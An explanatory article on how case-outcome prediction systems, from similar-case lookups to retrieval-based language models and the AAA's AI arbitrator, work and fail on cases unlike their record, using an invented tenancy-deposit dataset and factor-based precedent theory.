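# Systems that suggest outcomes from past decisions, and how they fail on cases unlike their record

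## How does a system turn past decisions into a suggested outcome?

Courts, arbitration bodies, public agencies and insurers decide many similar cases, and some now use software that compares the facts of a new case with earlier cases and proposes an outcome, which a person then adopts or rejects. Researchers in AI and law were building such programs in the 1980s, but for a long time someone had to enter the facts of each case by hand. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can read the papers as the parties filed them, and institutions have begun to try such software on binding decisions.

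A system's *record* is its store of past cases, each with its facts and its outcome. A *suggestion* is the outcome the system proposes for a new case.

Software that works from past decisions can suggest an outcome without containing the rule that a judge deciding the case from scratch would apply to the facts. If landlords with good paperwork have usually won, the software will suggest a favourable outcome for a new landlord with good paperwork, even if nothing in the software represents why paperwork matters.

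### A record of 1,000 deposit disputes

This example uses an invented record of 1,000 disputes over tenancy deposits. In each, the landlord kept money for damage after the tenant moved out, and an adjudicator decided from the documents alone who should get it. One side always gets the full sum, though real adjudicators often split it. The record holds only one fact about each case, which is what evidence the landlord had of the flat's condition when the tenancy began. Such evidence might include an inventory, which is a list of the flat's contents and their condition.

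| Landlord's evidence | Disputes | Landlord won | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed inventory and photographs | 400 | 340 | 85% |
| Inventory only | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| No inventory | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| All disputes | 1,000 | 490 | 49% |

A case's *label* is the outcome stored with it, "landlord" or "tenant". The *base rate* of landlord wins, 49% in the bottom row, is how often landlords win before anyone looks at the facts. A case's *fact pattern* is all the facts that make up the case, including those for which this record has no field, such as the age of the carpet and the tenant's e-mails about a leaking roof.

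### Looking up similar cases

The simplest design looks up similar past cases. Suppose a landlord with a signed inventory and photographs claims for a stained carpet. The system ranks the past cases by their resemblance to this one, takes the closest *k*, and reports how they ended. It estimates the landlord's chances as the share of those *k* cases that landlords won. If the only recorded fact to compare is whether there was a signed inventory, all 400 cases with one tie for closest, so the system reports 340 wins out of 400, or 85%.

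Ranking starts to matter when the record is richer. If the record has fields, the system can count the ones that match and give some of them more weight. If it has texts, a common method is to turn each text into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The system then measures the angle between lists. Either way, the measure someone chose determines which cases count as similar. Two decisions can be rated as similar because both discuss carpets, even though one was decided on the basis of a signature and the other on the lack of one.

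The suggested outcome also depends on how many neighbours the system shows. If it shows 20 of the 400 cases, the reader should expect 17 landlord wins, but chance alone will put the number between 15 and 19 in about nine draws out of ten. The same landlord might see 75% or 95%. An advantage of this design is that the reader can open the 20 cases and check whether they are really alike. Chinese courts, whose software includes Shanghai's well-known 206 system for criminal cases, give their judges similar-case search tools of this kind.

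### Training a model to estimate the chances

A trained model doesn't go back to individual cases. It boils the record down to a formula that turns facts into a probability. The standard textbook version, logistic regression, works with odds, that is, wins set against losses. For the deposit record it looks like this, where *p* is the probability that the landlord wins and each bracket is 1 if the fact is present and 0 if not:

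log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (inventory) + *b*₂ × (signed, with photographs)

Training searches for the values of *b*₀, *b*₁ and *b*₂ that make the labels in the record most probable. Here these values are about −2.20, 1.79 and 2.14, which are easier to read as odds. A landlord with no inventory has odds of winning of 1 to 9 (30 wins against 270 losses). An inventory multiplies the odds by 6, raising them to 2 to 3, or a 40% chance. A signature and photographs multiply them by a further 8.5, raising them to 17 to 3, or 85%. If the operator sets the system to suggest the likelier winner, it suggests "landlord" for the 400 cases with a signed inventory and "tenant" for the other 600.

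Here the formula only gives back the table, but it becomes useful with real records, which have dozens of facts. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, more than there are cases here, and many of those combinations would have no past case. The formula fills the gaps by assuming that each fact multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other facts are. More elaborate models relax that assumption and learn from the data how combinations of facts affect the odds, but they are still trained to reproduce the labels.

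### Having a language model draft the decision

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. A developer can get it to suggest decisions by training it further on past ones, which adjusts the model's internal numbers. Alternatively, the developer can leave the model unchanged and have a search tool find relevant past decisions and add them to the model's input along with the new file. This second method is called *retrieval-augmented generation*. Developers often combine the two.

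Past decisions can influence a draft through training or retrieval, without any table of percentages. If a developer trains the model on the 1,000 deposit decisions, a win for the landlord becomes the likelier ending for a new draft that mentions a signed inventory with photographs, because 85% of the training texts that mention one end that way. With retrieval, the draft is influenced by the decisions the search fetches. Suppose the landlord has an unsigned inventory, and the tool fetches five decisions at random from past cases of that kind. Landlords lost 60% of those cases, but almost one in three such draws will contain a majority of landlord wins. How far the draft then leans towards the landlord depends on the model, its instructions and the reasoning in the five texts.

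A search tool returns past cases and a trained model returns a probability, while a language model returns a decision with reasons, such as that the claim fails because the inventory is unsigned and the tenant disputes it. A language model can take in facts that no field records, like the e-mails about the roof, and can apply a statute that the developer has given it. It normally gives no percentage, though, so its draft can read just as firmly when adjudicators have split 60 to 40 on similar cases as when they have split 90 to 10.

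### Accuracy and calibration

*Accuracy* is the share of suggestions that match the label. Scored on the deposit record, the suggestion "landlord" matches in 340 of the 400 cases with a signed inventory, and "tenant" matches in 180 of the 300 with an inventory only and in 270 of the 300 without one. That makes 790 out of 1,000, or 79%. (A serious test uses cases that the developer kept out of the training, since a flexible model can more or less memorise the ones it has seen.)

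Whether 79% is good depends on the base rate. A system that ignored the evidence and always suggested "tenant" would match in 510 cases, so using the evidence adds 28 percentage points. If tenants had won nine disputes in ten, the same system would score 90%. The overall figure also averages over very different groups. For landlords who have only an unsigned inventory, the suggestion failed to match the decision in four out of ten past cases.

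A system is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the suggestions it gives at 80% confidence prove correct. If the system favoured the same side as before in every case but attached 99% confidence to every suggestion, its accuracy would still be 79%, but it would be badly calibrated. At that confidence, it should be wrong in about 4 of the 400 cases with a signed inventory, and it is wrong in 60. A system can also be well calibrated but useless, such as one that gives every landlord a 49% chance, which is perfectly calibrated over the whole record. An adjudicator deciding how much weight to put on a suggestion needs the system to be both accurate and well calibrated for the kind of case being decided.

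### Decided, rightly decided, and what came after

So far, "correct" has meant only that the suggestion matches the label, which is what the adjudicator decided. A reader may take the suggestion for an answer to a different question.

One such question is what the adjudicator should have decided, given the law and the evidence. The record doesn't include this. It labels mistaken decisions the same way as correct ones, so a system that reproduces a mistake is scored as accurate on that case. Developers can have a panel of experts decide a sample of old files again, or they can check the results of appeals, but both substitutes are expensive, and the second covers only the cases that someone chose to appeal.

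The reader may instead want to know what happened after the decision. Judges who set bail, for example, want to know whether the defendant will come back to court, and if they release the defendant, court records will later show whether that happened. A model trained on past bail rulings estimates what a judge would do, while one trained on missed court dates estimates what a defendant would do. Both produce a percentage, so it's easy to mistake one for the other. In the deposit disputes, the later event might be whether the landlord and tenant ended up in court, and 79% accuracy on the labels doesn't measure how well the system would predict that.

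### A live system: the AAA's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is a not-for-profit body that administers arbitration, in which the parties to a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker settle it with a binding ruling, called an award. On 3 November 2025 it opened an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that need no witness hearings. The AAA's launch notice, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), says the system was trained on the association's own construction awards and refined with examples labelled by experts. The law firm Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) puts the number of awards at more than 1,500 and notes that the documents-only limit excludes any case that depends on whether to believe a witness. The AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA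 AI Arbitrator* (October 2025) answers "Not yet" to the question of whether the tool suits complex or subjective cases.

Both sides must opt in to the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator. A commentary on the legal site Mondaq, *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*, gives the claimant's fee as $2,500 and describes three rounds of written submissions at ten-day intervals. The software then summarises the claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties check the summaries and comment on them. It picks a human arbitrator from the association's roster, whom either party can reject. According to the product's own page, *AI Arbitrator*, the software next prepares summaries and then analyses of the key issues, receives the arbitrator's feedback on them, and drafts an award. The arbitrator revises the draft as needed and issues it. The parties never see the analysis of the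 issues or the draft, so they can correct a misreading of their own papers but can't tell how much of the final award a person changed. At the time of the Mondaq commentary, the association had not published firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must review the file.

The tool follows the language-model design, though "trained" may mean several things. McKinsey, the consultancy that helped build the tool, says its team studied how arbitrators assess evidence and break down claims, then wrote that knowledge into prompts and "agents", components that each handle one task. The American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* adds that the models work from defined collections of text and use retrieval-augmented generation. Neither account makes clear whether the 1,500 awards changed a model's internal numbers, served as texts for the system to retrieve, or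 mainly helped the developers write and test the instructions. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know which past awards influenced a particular draft.

In May 2026, the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) described a tool for construction cases only, with other types to follow later in the year. The American Arbitration Association now offers it for commercial cases as well, but still only for cases with two parties, decided on documents alone.

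The American Arbitration Association's February slide deck, *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), reports a test against completed cases before the launch and names "human parity" as the benchmark. Neither the deck, the launch notice nor the product page gives a score. Such a test measures how often the system agrees with what arbitrators decided. To judge parity, a reader would also need to know how often two arbitrators given the same file agree with each other. A score of 79%, for example, would be poor if they agree 95% of the time, but about as good as one could hope for if they agree 80% of the time.

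The American Arbitration Association says the tool is 20–25% faster and 35–45% cheaper. These figures deserve some caution because, at least originally, they didn't come from finished cases. The association was already giving the 20–25% figure in October 2025, before the launch, as a result of early testing. Quinn Emanuel reported that, as of March 2026, the tool had yet to issue its first award, partly because both parties must consent.

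In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association added a Resolution Simulator, which one party can use alone to get a non-binding decision. The simulator uses the same reasoning as the association's AI arbitrator and helps a party see how an arbitrator *may* resolve the dispute (American Arbitration Association, 2026). Its output is a forecast of what an arbitrator will decide, whereas a draft award is supposed to be the right decision. *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* warns against confusing the two products, because one ends in a binding award and the other in a planning aid. But if the same analysis feeds both, the forecast and the draft award will tend to match, and both will be right only to the extent that arbitrators usually are.

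### What institutions hope to gain

Speed and cost can decide whether a small dispute gets a hearing at all. In August, the Toronto firm ADR Chambers (2026) launched aiADR, a platform on which software decides small claims and a human arbitrator reviews each award before release. The firm's president said at the launch that resolving such disputes had taken too much time and money for the amounts at stake. The firm promises a fixed fee and a result in under two months. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, makes the same argument for small businesses and individuals who would otherwise be deterred by legal bills, but worries that giving small cases cheap automated procedures and large ones full human attention would create two classes of justice.

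The other hope is that these systems will treat similar cases alike. People who decide cases get tired, hurried and biased, the American Arbitration Association argues, while software can read every line of every file. Quinn Emanuel also says the approach offers some predictability, but reports that sceptics doubt software can be programmed to weigh evidence and reach a just outcome.

The deposit record shows why it is reasonable to hope that a model would make decisions more consistent. Of the 300 cases with an unsigned inventory, adjudicators decided 120 for the landlord and 180 for the tenant. Suppose the split is partly because some adjudicators accept unsigned inventories and others don't. Two landlords with the same papers then get different answers depending on who decides their case. A trained model that gives both the same suggestion would remove that difference, provided the adjudicators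 follow it. (A language model can give two different drafts for one file, so its developer has to test for this.) But the trained model would suggest "tenant" in all 300 cases, including any that a landlord won for a good reason the record has no field for.

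## What happens when a new case differs from the record?

A new case can differ from the old ones in several ways. It may involve a good reason that the record has no field for. The mix of disputes or the law may change, or a landlord may bring a kind of evidence that no earlier landlord had. Only some of these differences make the system's percentages wrong. An unrecorded fact may not affect the system's input at all.

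Let *x* stand for the recorded facts of a case and *y* for its outcome. P(*x*) is how common each combination of facts is, and P(*y*) is how common each outcome is. P(*y*|*x*), the probability of *y* given *x*, is how often cases with those facts end in that outcome. In the deposit record, P(landlord) is 49% and P(landlord | signed, photographs) is 85%. Statisticians call any change that makes new cases differ statistically from the record a *distribution shift*.

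### Changes in the facts, the outcomes or the law

Suppose a large letting agent closes, and its landlords start writing their own inventories without getting a signature. Of the next 1,000 disputes, only 100 have a signed inventory with photographs, 600 have an inventory only, and 300 have none. Adjudicators decide each kind of dispute as before. P(*x*) has changed but P(*y*|*x*) hasn't, which is called *covariate shift* ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input). The system's percentages are still right, but twice as many disputes now fall in the group where its suggestion is wrong four times in ten.

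In *label shift*, the proportions of the outcomes change, but the cases with each outcome look the same as before. Suppose tenants who know they are in the wrong start to pay up early, and this removes half of the disputes that landlords would have won, regardless of the landlord's evidence. Landlords win 245 of the remaining 755 disputes, so P(landlord) falls from 49% to 32%. The winning landlords have the same evidence as before (69% of them have a signed inventory and photographs), so P(*x*|*y*) does not change. But the odds of a landlord win halve in every group. For landlords with a signed inventory and photographs, the odds fall from 17:3 to 8.5:3, which is a 74% chance of winning, while the system still shows 85%.

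*Concept drift* means that the same facts now lead to a different outcome. Suppose a new rule requires adjudicators to accept an unsigned inventory unless the tenant objected within a week of moving in, and landlords with an unsigned inventory now win 70% of the time instead of 40%. P(*y*|*x*) has changed, but the system still suggests "tenant" in these cases and is wrong 70% of the time.

The table shows how often landlords win after each change, and how often the suggestions of the unchanged system match the decision.

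| | Signed, with photographs | Inventory only | No inventory | Suggestions that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 85% | 40% | 10% | 79% |
| Covariate shift | 85% | 40% | 10% | 72% |
| Label shift | 74% | 25% | 5% | 82% |
| Concept drift | 85% | 70% | 10% | 70% |

The label shift raises accuracy but makes every percentage the system shows too high, while the covariate shift lowers accuracy and leaves every percentage right. An adjudicator who relies on the 85% and an operator who watches the accuracy would therefore notice different problems. In practice, such shifts tend to occur together. For example, a new rule on unsigned inventories would soon affect which landlords get a signature and which tenants dispute a claim.

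### Values and facts that the record lacks

A landlord may file a video of the flat made on the day the tenant moved in. The video fits none of the record's three categories of evidence, so the result depends on how the developer coded them. If nobody ticks "inventory" or "signed, with photographs" for the video, both brackets in the logistic formula are 0 and it returns its starting value of 10%. This is the same result a landlord with no evidence would get, although the video is perhaps the best evidence of all.

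A case's numbers can also fall outside the range in the record. Suppose the record includes the amount in dispute, the largest past claim is £3,000, and a landlord now claims £20,000 for a gutted kitchen. No past claim was that large, so the record can't show how often landlords win such claims. The system will still produce a figure, but it will come from the system's design rather than from any adjudicator's decision.

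An *unrecorded fact* is harder to deal with than an unfamiliar category or an enormous claim, because it doesn't show up as something odd in the input. Suppose a pipe bursts in the flat upstairs and the water ruins the tenant's carpet. The cause of the damage ought to decide the dispute, but the record has no field for cause.

### Lookups and decision trees

A search for the 20 closest cases returns 20 cases even if none of them is close to the new one. For the £20,000 claim, a search by amount would return the claims just under £3,000 and report how those ended. A developer can display the distances or set a cut-off, but the basic method does neither.

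Searches through text work the same way. *JuDGE* (2025), a benchmark for programs that draft Chinese court judgments, used a search that returned the ten top-ranked results, which sometimes included several irrelevant statutes. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that a better similarity measure won't solve this problem in law. Systems with retrieval tend to cite real documents, but these may be out of date or incomplete, and a document similar to the question may still be legally inadequate.

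A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests that ends in a percentage. One branch might test whether the claim exceeds £500, then whether it exceeds £2,000, and end with the share of claims above £2,000 that landlords won, say 30%. The branch has no further tests, so it gives the same 30% for a claim of £2,500, £20,000 or £2 million. Larger models that average or add up many trees level off in the same way. The tree's figure for the gutted kitchen was at least true of the nearest past cases, but the tree doesn't show the reader that those cases are £17,000 away.

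### Why some models grow more certain with distance

In a logistic model, the predicted odds don't level off as an input grows. Suppose *x* is the number of dated photographs the landlord files, and the log-odds of a landlord win are 0.5*x*. With two photographs the log-odds are 1, or odds of about 2.7 to 1, which is a 73% chance of winning. With ten they are 5, or about 148 to 1, which is 99.3%. If no landlord in the record filed more than four photographs, the data support the formula only up to 88%. The rise from 88% to 99.3% depends on the assumption that every extra photograph multiplies the odds by 1.65, but the tenth picture of one wall probably proves nothing that the ninth didn't.

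*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a more flexible model, a very common kind of neural network, has the same defect. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. In a *ReLU* (rectified linear unit) network, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

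The proof groups possible inputs into regions according to which of the network's units output zero. Within each region, the network computes one weighted sum of the inputs, plus a constant, for each possible outcome. There are finitely many units, so there are finitely many regions. Each region has flat sides and no dents, so a straight line can't leave it and later re-enter it.

Now take any case and multiply all its input numbers by a growing factor α. The case travels outward along a straight line. It can cross into a new region only a limited number of times, so after some point it stays in one region for good. There the network's score for outcome *k* is

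score*ₖ* = α × *sₖ* + *aₖ*

where *sₖ* and *aₖ* no longer change. The outcome with the largest *sₖ* pulls ahead, and its lead over each of the others grows in proportion to α. The last step of the network turns the scores into probabilities, and the leading outcome gets

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−lead))

where the sum runs over the other outcomes. As the leads grow, the sum shrinks towards zero and the confidence approaches 100%. With only two outcomes, this is the logistic formula over again. The proof covers almost every direction in which a case can travel, and assumes only that no two outcomes have identical weights in the same region, which would hardly ever happen in a normally trained network.

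Hein and colleagues also tested this on image classifiers. They multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor, and the typical factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence ranged from 1.5 to 28, depending on which images the network had been trained on. A network trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of object also had an average confidence of 80% on pictures of house numbers, where every possible answer was wrong. After they trained networks to be unsure about noise, the average for house numbers fell to 26%, but even those networks reached 99.9% confidence on noise multiplied by a large enough factor.

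The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without bound. In a record of decisions, amounts of money and days of delay can, but yes-or-no fields can't. Neither can the brightness of a pixel. Some networks also behave differently. Hein and colleagues proved that in a radial basis function network, which relies on distance to the training examples, confidence falls towards an even split far from the data. That is better than false certainty, but an adjudicator who sees 50% can't tell whether similar past decisions were evenly divided or there weren't any.

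### Language models and the cases supplied to them

When a search tool gives a language model poor matches, the quality of the draft depends on whether the model ignores them, and several recent experiments suggest that models often don't. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) reports that most of the models it covers tend to answer even when the supplied text is insufficient, and that larger models are not clearly better.

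Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, ran a legal version of the test, using passages from US court opinions that cite an earlier case. The model had to pick what the earlier case had decided from five candidates, or choose "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir had replaced the right answer with a similar statement from an unrelated case. Six text-generating models still picked one of the candidates in 38% to 86% of those items. Most of the six were small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, and answering multiple-choice questions differs from drafting decisions, so a working system might do much better or worse. But these models could choose "none of these", an option that a system drafting from retrieved cases usually lacks.

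*Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to how an agency or insurer might work. A model received a written policy, a new request and three past cases. In one request, a customer wanted a refund for a video game after three hours of play because an update had removed a feature that the shop advertised. The policy guaranteed refunds only below two hours and left the rest to discretion. The three past cases had the same complaint, but each also included a strong reason for denial. One customer, for example, had played for 120 hours. When those cases were recorded as denied, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the new request in none of six tries. When only the three outcomes were changed to "approve", it approved the request in all six, and in one of these its stated reason was the similar past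 cases.

Yao and colleagues repeated this with 65 requests, all of them close calls for DeepSeek. In the most telling comparison, the past cases were copies of the new request with a few details changed so that the policy called for denial. The model approved 59% of the new requests when given only the facts of those cases, and 29% when each case was also marked "deny". The denials in the past cases were correct, but they depended on details that the new requests didn't have.

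In this experiment, past outcomes had less influence when the past cases were variations on some other request under the same policy. Switching those outcomes from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by only 9 percentage points, a statistically uncertain effect, compared with 43 points when the past cases were near-copies of the request itself. The facts of the past cases also had a separate effect. Approvals were 22 points lower beside cases that deserved approval than beside cases that deserved denial, possibly because the request looked weak next to stronger ones. The large effect of near-copies is the main concern for a decision-maker, who most needs the model to detect a difference when a new case matches past ones in everything except one decisive detail.

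After a change in the law, a past case can match a new one on every fact and still be a bad guide. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 points on which official guidance had reversed, 100 of them in law, including the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies. The study added a single outdated document to questions that a model had answered correctly on its own. Llama then got 30% of those questions wrong and Qwen 37%, though neither was told to trust the document. When told to follow it, they got 66% and 75% wrong. These are older, openly available models, but one outdated document also overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers by the newer GPT-5.5.

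Ahmed and colleagues kept an old document unchanged and moved only the date of the question from before the reversal to after it, and the models' answers hardly changed. When the prompt explicitly stated when the old guidance had ceased to apply, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases, and the largest Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. An operator could therefore store with each past decision the date on which the rule behind it lapsed, provided that somebody keeps those dates current.

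Always preferring the newest law would also be a mistake, since a tenancy that began before a new inventory rule may still fall under the old one. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) reports that models scored over 70% at picking the applicable version of a law when the new version governed, but below 25% when the old one did. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested five models on 312 questions about German statutes and concluded that a system should enforce a rule's period of validity as a hard constraint instead of leaving the model to weigh it. Stronger models may not solve the problem. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found that legal language models struggle to tell helpful citations from misleading ones, and that larger models rely more on false sources that look authoritative.

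### Shortcuts

A model can also fail on a case that looks ordinary if it relies on what researchers call a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the outcome in the record without being a reason for it. Suppose one letting agent insists on signed inventories and files every dispute on its own printed form. A model trained on the texts may learn to treat the form's opening sentence as a sign that the landlord will win. It will do well in testing because the test cases come from the same record, where the form and signed inventories go together. If the agent then puts the form online and landlords with no inventory start using it, the model may wrongly predict that they will win.

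In *Knowledge is Power*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for shortcuts in models that predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. They masked one word at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. For Legal-BERT, a model trained on legal texts, the most influential words were mostly punctuation marks and words like "the". In one case, removing an opening bracket changed the prediction from no violation to violations of five articles of the human rights convention.

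It is less clear how often this happens. The paper's text says Legal-BERT changed at least 14.40% of its judgments after irrelevant edits, but the paper's detailed results for the human rights cases show less than 0.5% for every type of edit. Another model, Longformer, changed 8.5% of its predictions in one of the two human rights tasks when Chen and colleagues masked function words. The bracket example is therefore better evidence that such reversals occur than of how common they are.

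Later work found a shortcut that matters more in practice, which is wording that can reveal the result. Most legal prediction models learn from published judgments, which judges write after deciding the case. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) examined 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, using summaries drawn from the judgments. They used a language model to help pick out 200 three-word phrases that seemed to reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to". A model that saw only those phrases scored 56.1 on macro-F1, a scale up to 100 that gives each type of outcome equal weight. The same kind of model scored 62.3 with the full set of 5,000 phrases. Legal experts who had only the summaries and claim descriptions scored about 51.

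Claim forms don't contain the phrase "claimant failed to", because nobody has made that finding yet. A model that relies on such phrases would not have them in a live case. Watson and colleagues estimated the loss by deleting the 200 phrases from the test cases, and the score fell only to 60.9. When they also deleted the phrases from the training cases and retrained the model, it scored 61.6. The phrases were enough to produce a good score, but the model scored nearly as well without them.

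That is encouraging, but the list of phrases is rough. On a sample of 30, a law professor agreed with the language model's sorting only 53% of the time, and one listed phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", reads more like the name of a claim than its result. Deleting phrases also doesn't undo the judge's choice of which facts to mention. Watson and colleagues point to a 2021 experiment by Medvedeva and colleagues in which models for the human rights court did worse on documents from before the judgment, though those documents may also have lacked facts that mattered later.

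### The burst pipe

The tenant whose carpet was under the burst pipe can't point to any of these problems. The landlord keeps the deposit and files a signed inventory with photographs showing that the carpet was spotless when the tenancy began. An adjudicator who knew about the pipe would find for the tenant, who didn't cause the damage. But the system's record has a field only for the landlord's evidence, so there is nowhere to enter the tenant's evidence about the pipe.

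This dispute matches 400 past ones on that field, so a lookup, a decision tree, the logistic formula and a neural network would all put the landlord's chances at about 85%. The case is close to the data, so its position couldn't make a well-designed model less confident. No rule has changed, and the model hasn't learned a false cue, since good paperwork does help landlords.

The record may already contain burst pipes. Suppose that 8 of the 400 disputes involved water from another flat and that the tenant won all 8. Landlords then won 340 of the other 392, or 87%. The 85% is the correct average for the whole group, so the system is perfectly calibrated for that group, but a landlord's chance of winning a burst-pipe dispute is close to zero. If a hard winter raised the number of burst pipes from 8 to 100 in the next 400 disputes, landlords would win about 65% of them. To the operator this would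 look like concept drift, where the same recorded facts lead to different outcomes, even though every adjudicator was still applying the old rule.

A language model that reads the whole file has a better chance, because it can take the pipe into account if the tenant's e-mails mention it, even when the retrieved decisions all concern wine stains and cigarette burns and favour the landlord. But if the tenant thought the cause was obvious and wrote only that the claim was unfair, the model has no more information about the pipe than the table does. A model can also treat missing information as evidence that nothing is wrong. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested language models as checkers of whether documents were still current, and they caught fewer outdated ones when the file included a true statement that no replacement was on record. Similarly, a model can read a file that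 doesn't mention a pipe as a file about a careless tenant.

The operator could add a field for the cause of damage, which would help with future disputes once enough adjudicators had filled it in. For this tenant, the system shows 85% for the landlord, and nothing in its input could change that figure.

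## When do past cases settle a new one?

If the operator adds a field for the cause of damage and someone enters the burst pipe in it, the system now has the fact that should decide the dispute, but it may not give that fact enough weight. A lookup that counts matches across ten fields would score a past dispute nine out of ten whether the only difference was the cause of the damage or the colour of the carpet.

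Statistical distance measures how different two cases are, but not whether the difference would justify a different outcome. Lawyers argue about whether it would. One side says the new case is like a past one in the ways that mattered to the outcome, and the other looks for a relevant difference. A single difference can be enough, however many other facts match. Some researchers in AI and law have tried to describe this kind of argument precisely enough for a program to carry it out.

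### Factors and distinctions

The best-known early programs dealt with American trade secret law, under which a company can sue someone, often a former employee or competitor, for taking confidential information. HYPO, which Kevin Ashley described in 1991, compared cases along *dimensions*, ways the facts can favour one side more or less strongly. CATO, which Vincent Aleven developed later in the 1990s to teach case-based argument, used simpler units called *factors*.

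A *factor* is a typical fact that favours one side of a dispute. CATO has 26 factors, 13 for each side. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) lists them all. The company's case is stronger if it took security measures, or if the defendant bribed one of its employees. The defendant's case is stronger if the company had disclosed the information publicly, or if anyone could work it out by taking the product apart.

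Deposit disputes can be described in the same way. Suppose a signed inventory and photographs are factors that favour the landlord. Wear and tear, meaning that ordinary use would cause some of the damage, favours the tenant, as does an outside cause such as the burst pipe. Each past case then becomes a list of factors and a winner.

A *distinction* is a difference between a new case and a past one that weakens the past case as a guide. The new case may lack a factor that favoured the past winner, or it may have a factor for the past loser's side that the past case didn't have. For example, if a landlord once won with a signed inventory and photographs, there is a distinction if a new landlord has only the photographs, or has both but the tenant can prove that a pipe burst.

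A difference between two cases isn't a reason to distinguish them if it favors the side that won the first. If a landlord won despite wear and tear, a landlord in a new case without it has a stronger position. A lookup that counts matching fields would treat the missing wear and tear as a mismatch like any other.

In the refund experiment by Yao and colleagues, one past customer who was refused a refund had played for 120 hours. That was a distinction between the cases, because the hours favoured the shop and the new case had nothing like them. A lawyer would have disregarded that refusal, but the recorded refusals still swayed DeepSeek.

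### When a past case forces the outcome

The philosopher John Horty turned this way of reasoning into a formal theory in 2011. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) sets out one version, the *result model*, and tests it on data. In this model, a past win for one side forces the same outcome in a new case if there are no distinctions between the two, meaning that the new case has every factor that favoured the winner and no opposing factor that the past case lacked. Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori*, "with stronger reason". If a landlord won with a weaker case, a landlord with a stronger one should win too.

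In this example, the record contains a single decision. The landlord had a signed inventory and photographs, the tenant showed wear and tear, and the landlord won. The table shows how the rule applies to five new disputes.

| Landlord's factors | Tenant's factors | What the past case forces |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory, photographs | Wear and tear | Landlord wins |
| Inventory, photographs | None | Landlord wins |
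| Inventory, photographs | Outside cause | Nothing |
| Inventory, photographs | Wear and tear, outside cause | Nothing |
| Photographs | None | Nothing |

The first new dispute has the same factors as the past one, and the second is stronger for the landlord. In the third and fourth, the tenant has an argument that nobody had to answer in the past case. In the last, the landlord lacks the inventory, and the past landlord might have lost without it.

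When the rule gives no suggestion, the adjudicator is free to decide for either the tenant or the landlord, and the decision then joins the record. Four factors can combine in 16 ways, and this one past decision settles only two of them. For the tenant with the burst pipe, no suggestion is a better answer than 85% for the landlord, because the past case doesn't cover the dispute.

The rule also works for facts that come in degrees. Let *F* be the new case and *G* a past case that side *s* won. *G* forces a win for *s* if *F*(*d*) is at least as favourable to *s* as *G*(*d*) on every dimension *d*. Van Woerkom and colleagues give an example from criminal justice, in which a 30-year-old with five previous offences was judged a high risk. That decision forces the same judgment for a 24-year-old with ten, assuming that risk falls with age and rises with previous offences. In a deposit dispute,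 the dimension might be the age of the carpet. A landlord's win over a six-year-old carpet sets a precedent for a three-year-old one but not for a nine-year-old one, which might have worn out.

With some dimensions, such as age and number of offences, no record can settle every case. Suppose that being younger and having more offences both count towards a high-risk rating. Now imagine someone a year older than anyone the record classes as high risk, with one more offence than anyone it classes as low risk. The high-risk cases don't force a high rating, because all of those people were younger, and the low-risk cases don't force a low one, because all of those people had fewer offences. However many cases the operator adds, it's possible to construct another person like this. A neural network or a decision tree would still give this person a score.

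### A record that forces both outcomes

The record might also contain a second decision in which the landlord, like the first, had a signed inventory and photographs, and no factors favored the tenant, yet the tenant won.

A third landlord has a signed inventory and photographs, and the tenant again has no evidence. The first decision forces a win for the landlord, because a landlord with a weaker case won. The second forces a win for the tenant, because a tenant won on identical facts. A record that forces both outcomes for some set of facts is *inconsistent*.

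With only these four factors, a landlord's strongest case has an inventory and photographs, and no factor favoring the tenant. The tenant won such a case in the second decision, and every other tenant is in at least as good a position. The second decision therefore forces a win for the tenant in all 16 combinations, including the two in which the first decision forces a win for the landlord.

The second adjudicator may have made a mistake, or may have had a good reason that is missing from the record. Suppose the tenant did prove that a pipe had burst, and whoever entered the case left that out. Once someone adds the missing factor, the conflict disappears. The first decision forces a win for the landlord in two combinations, the second forces a win for the tenant in the eight that include an outside cause, and six remain open. An operator can therefore use an inconsistency to find which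 old files to reread, but not to determine whether the decision or the data entry was wrong.

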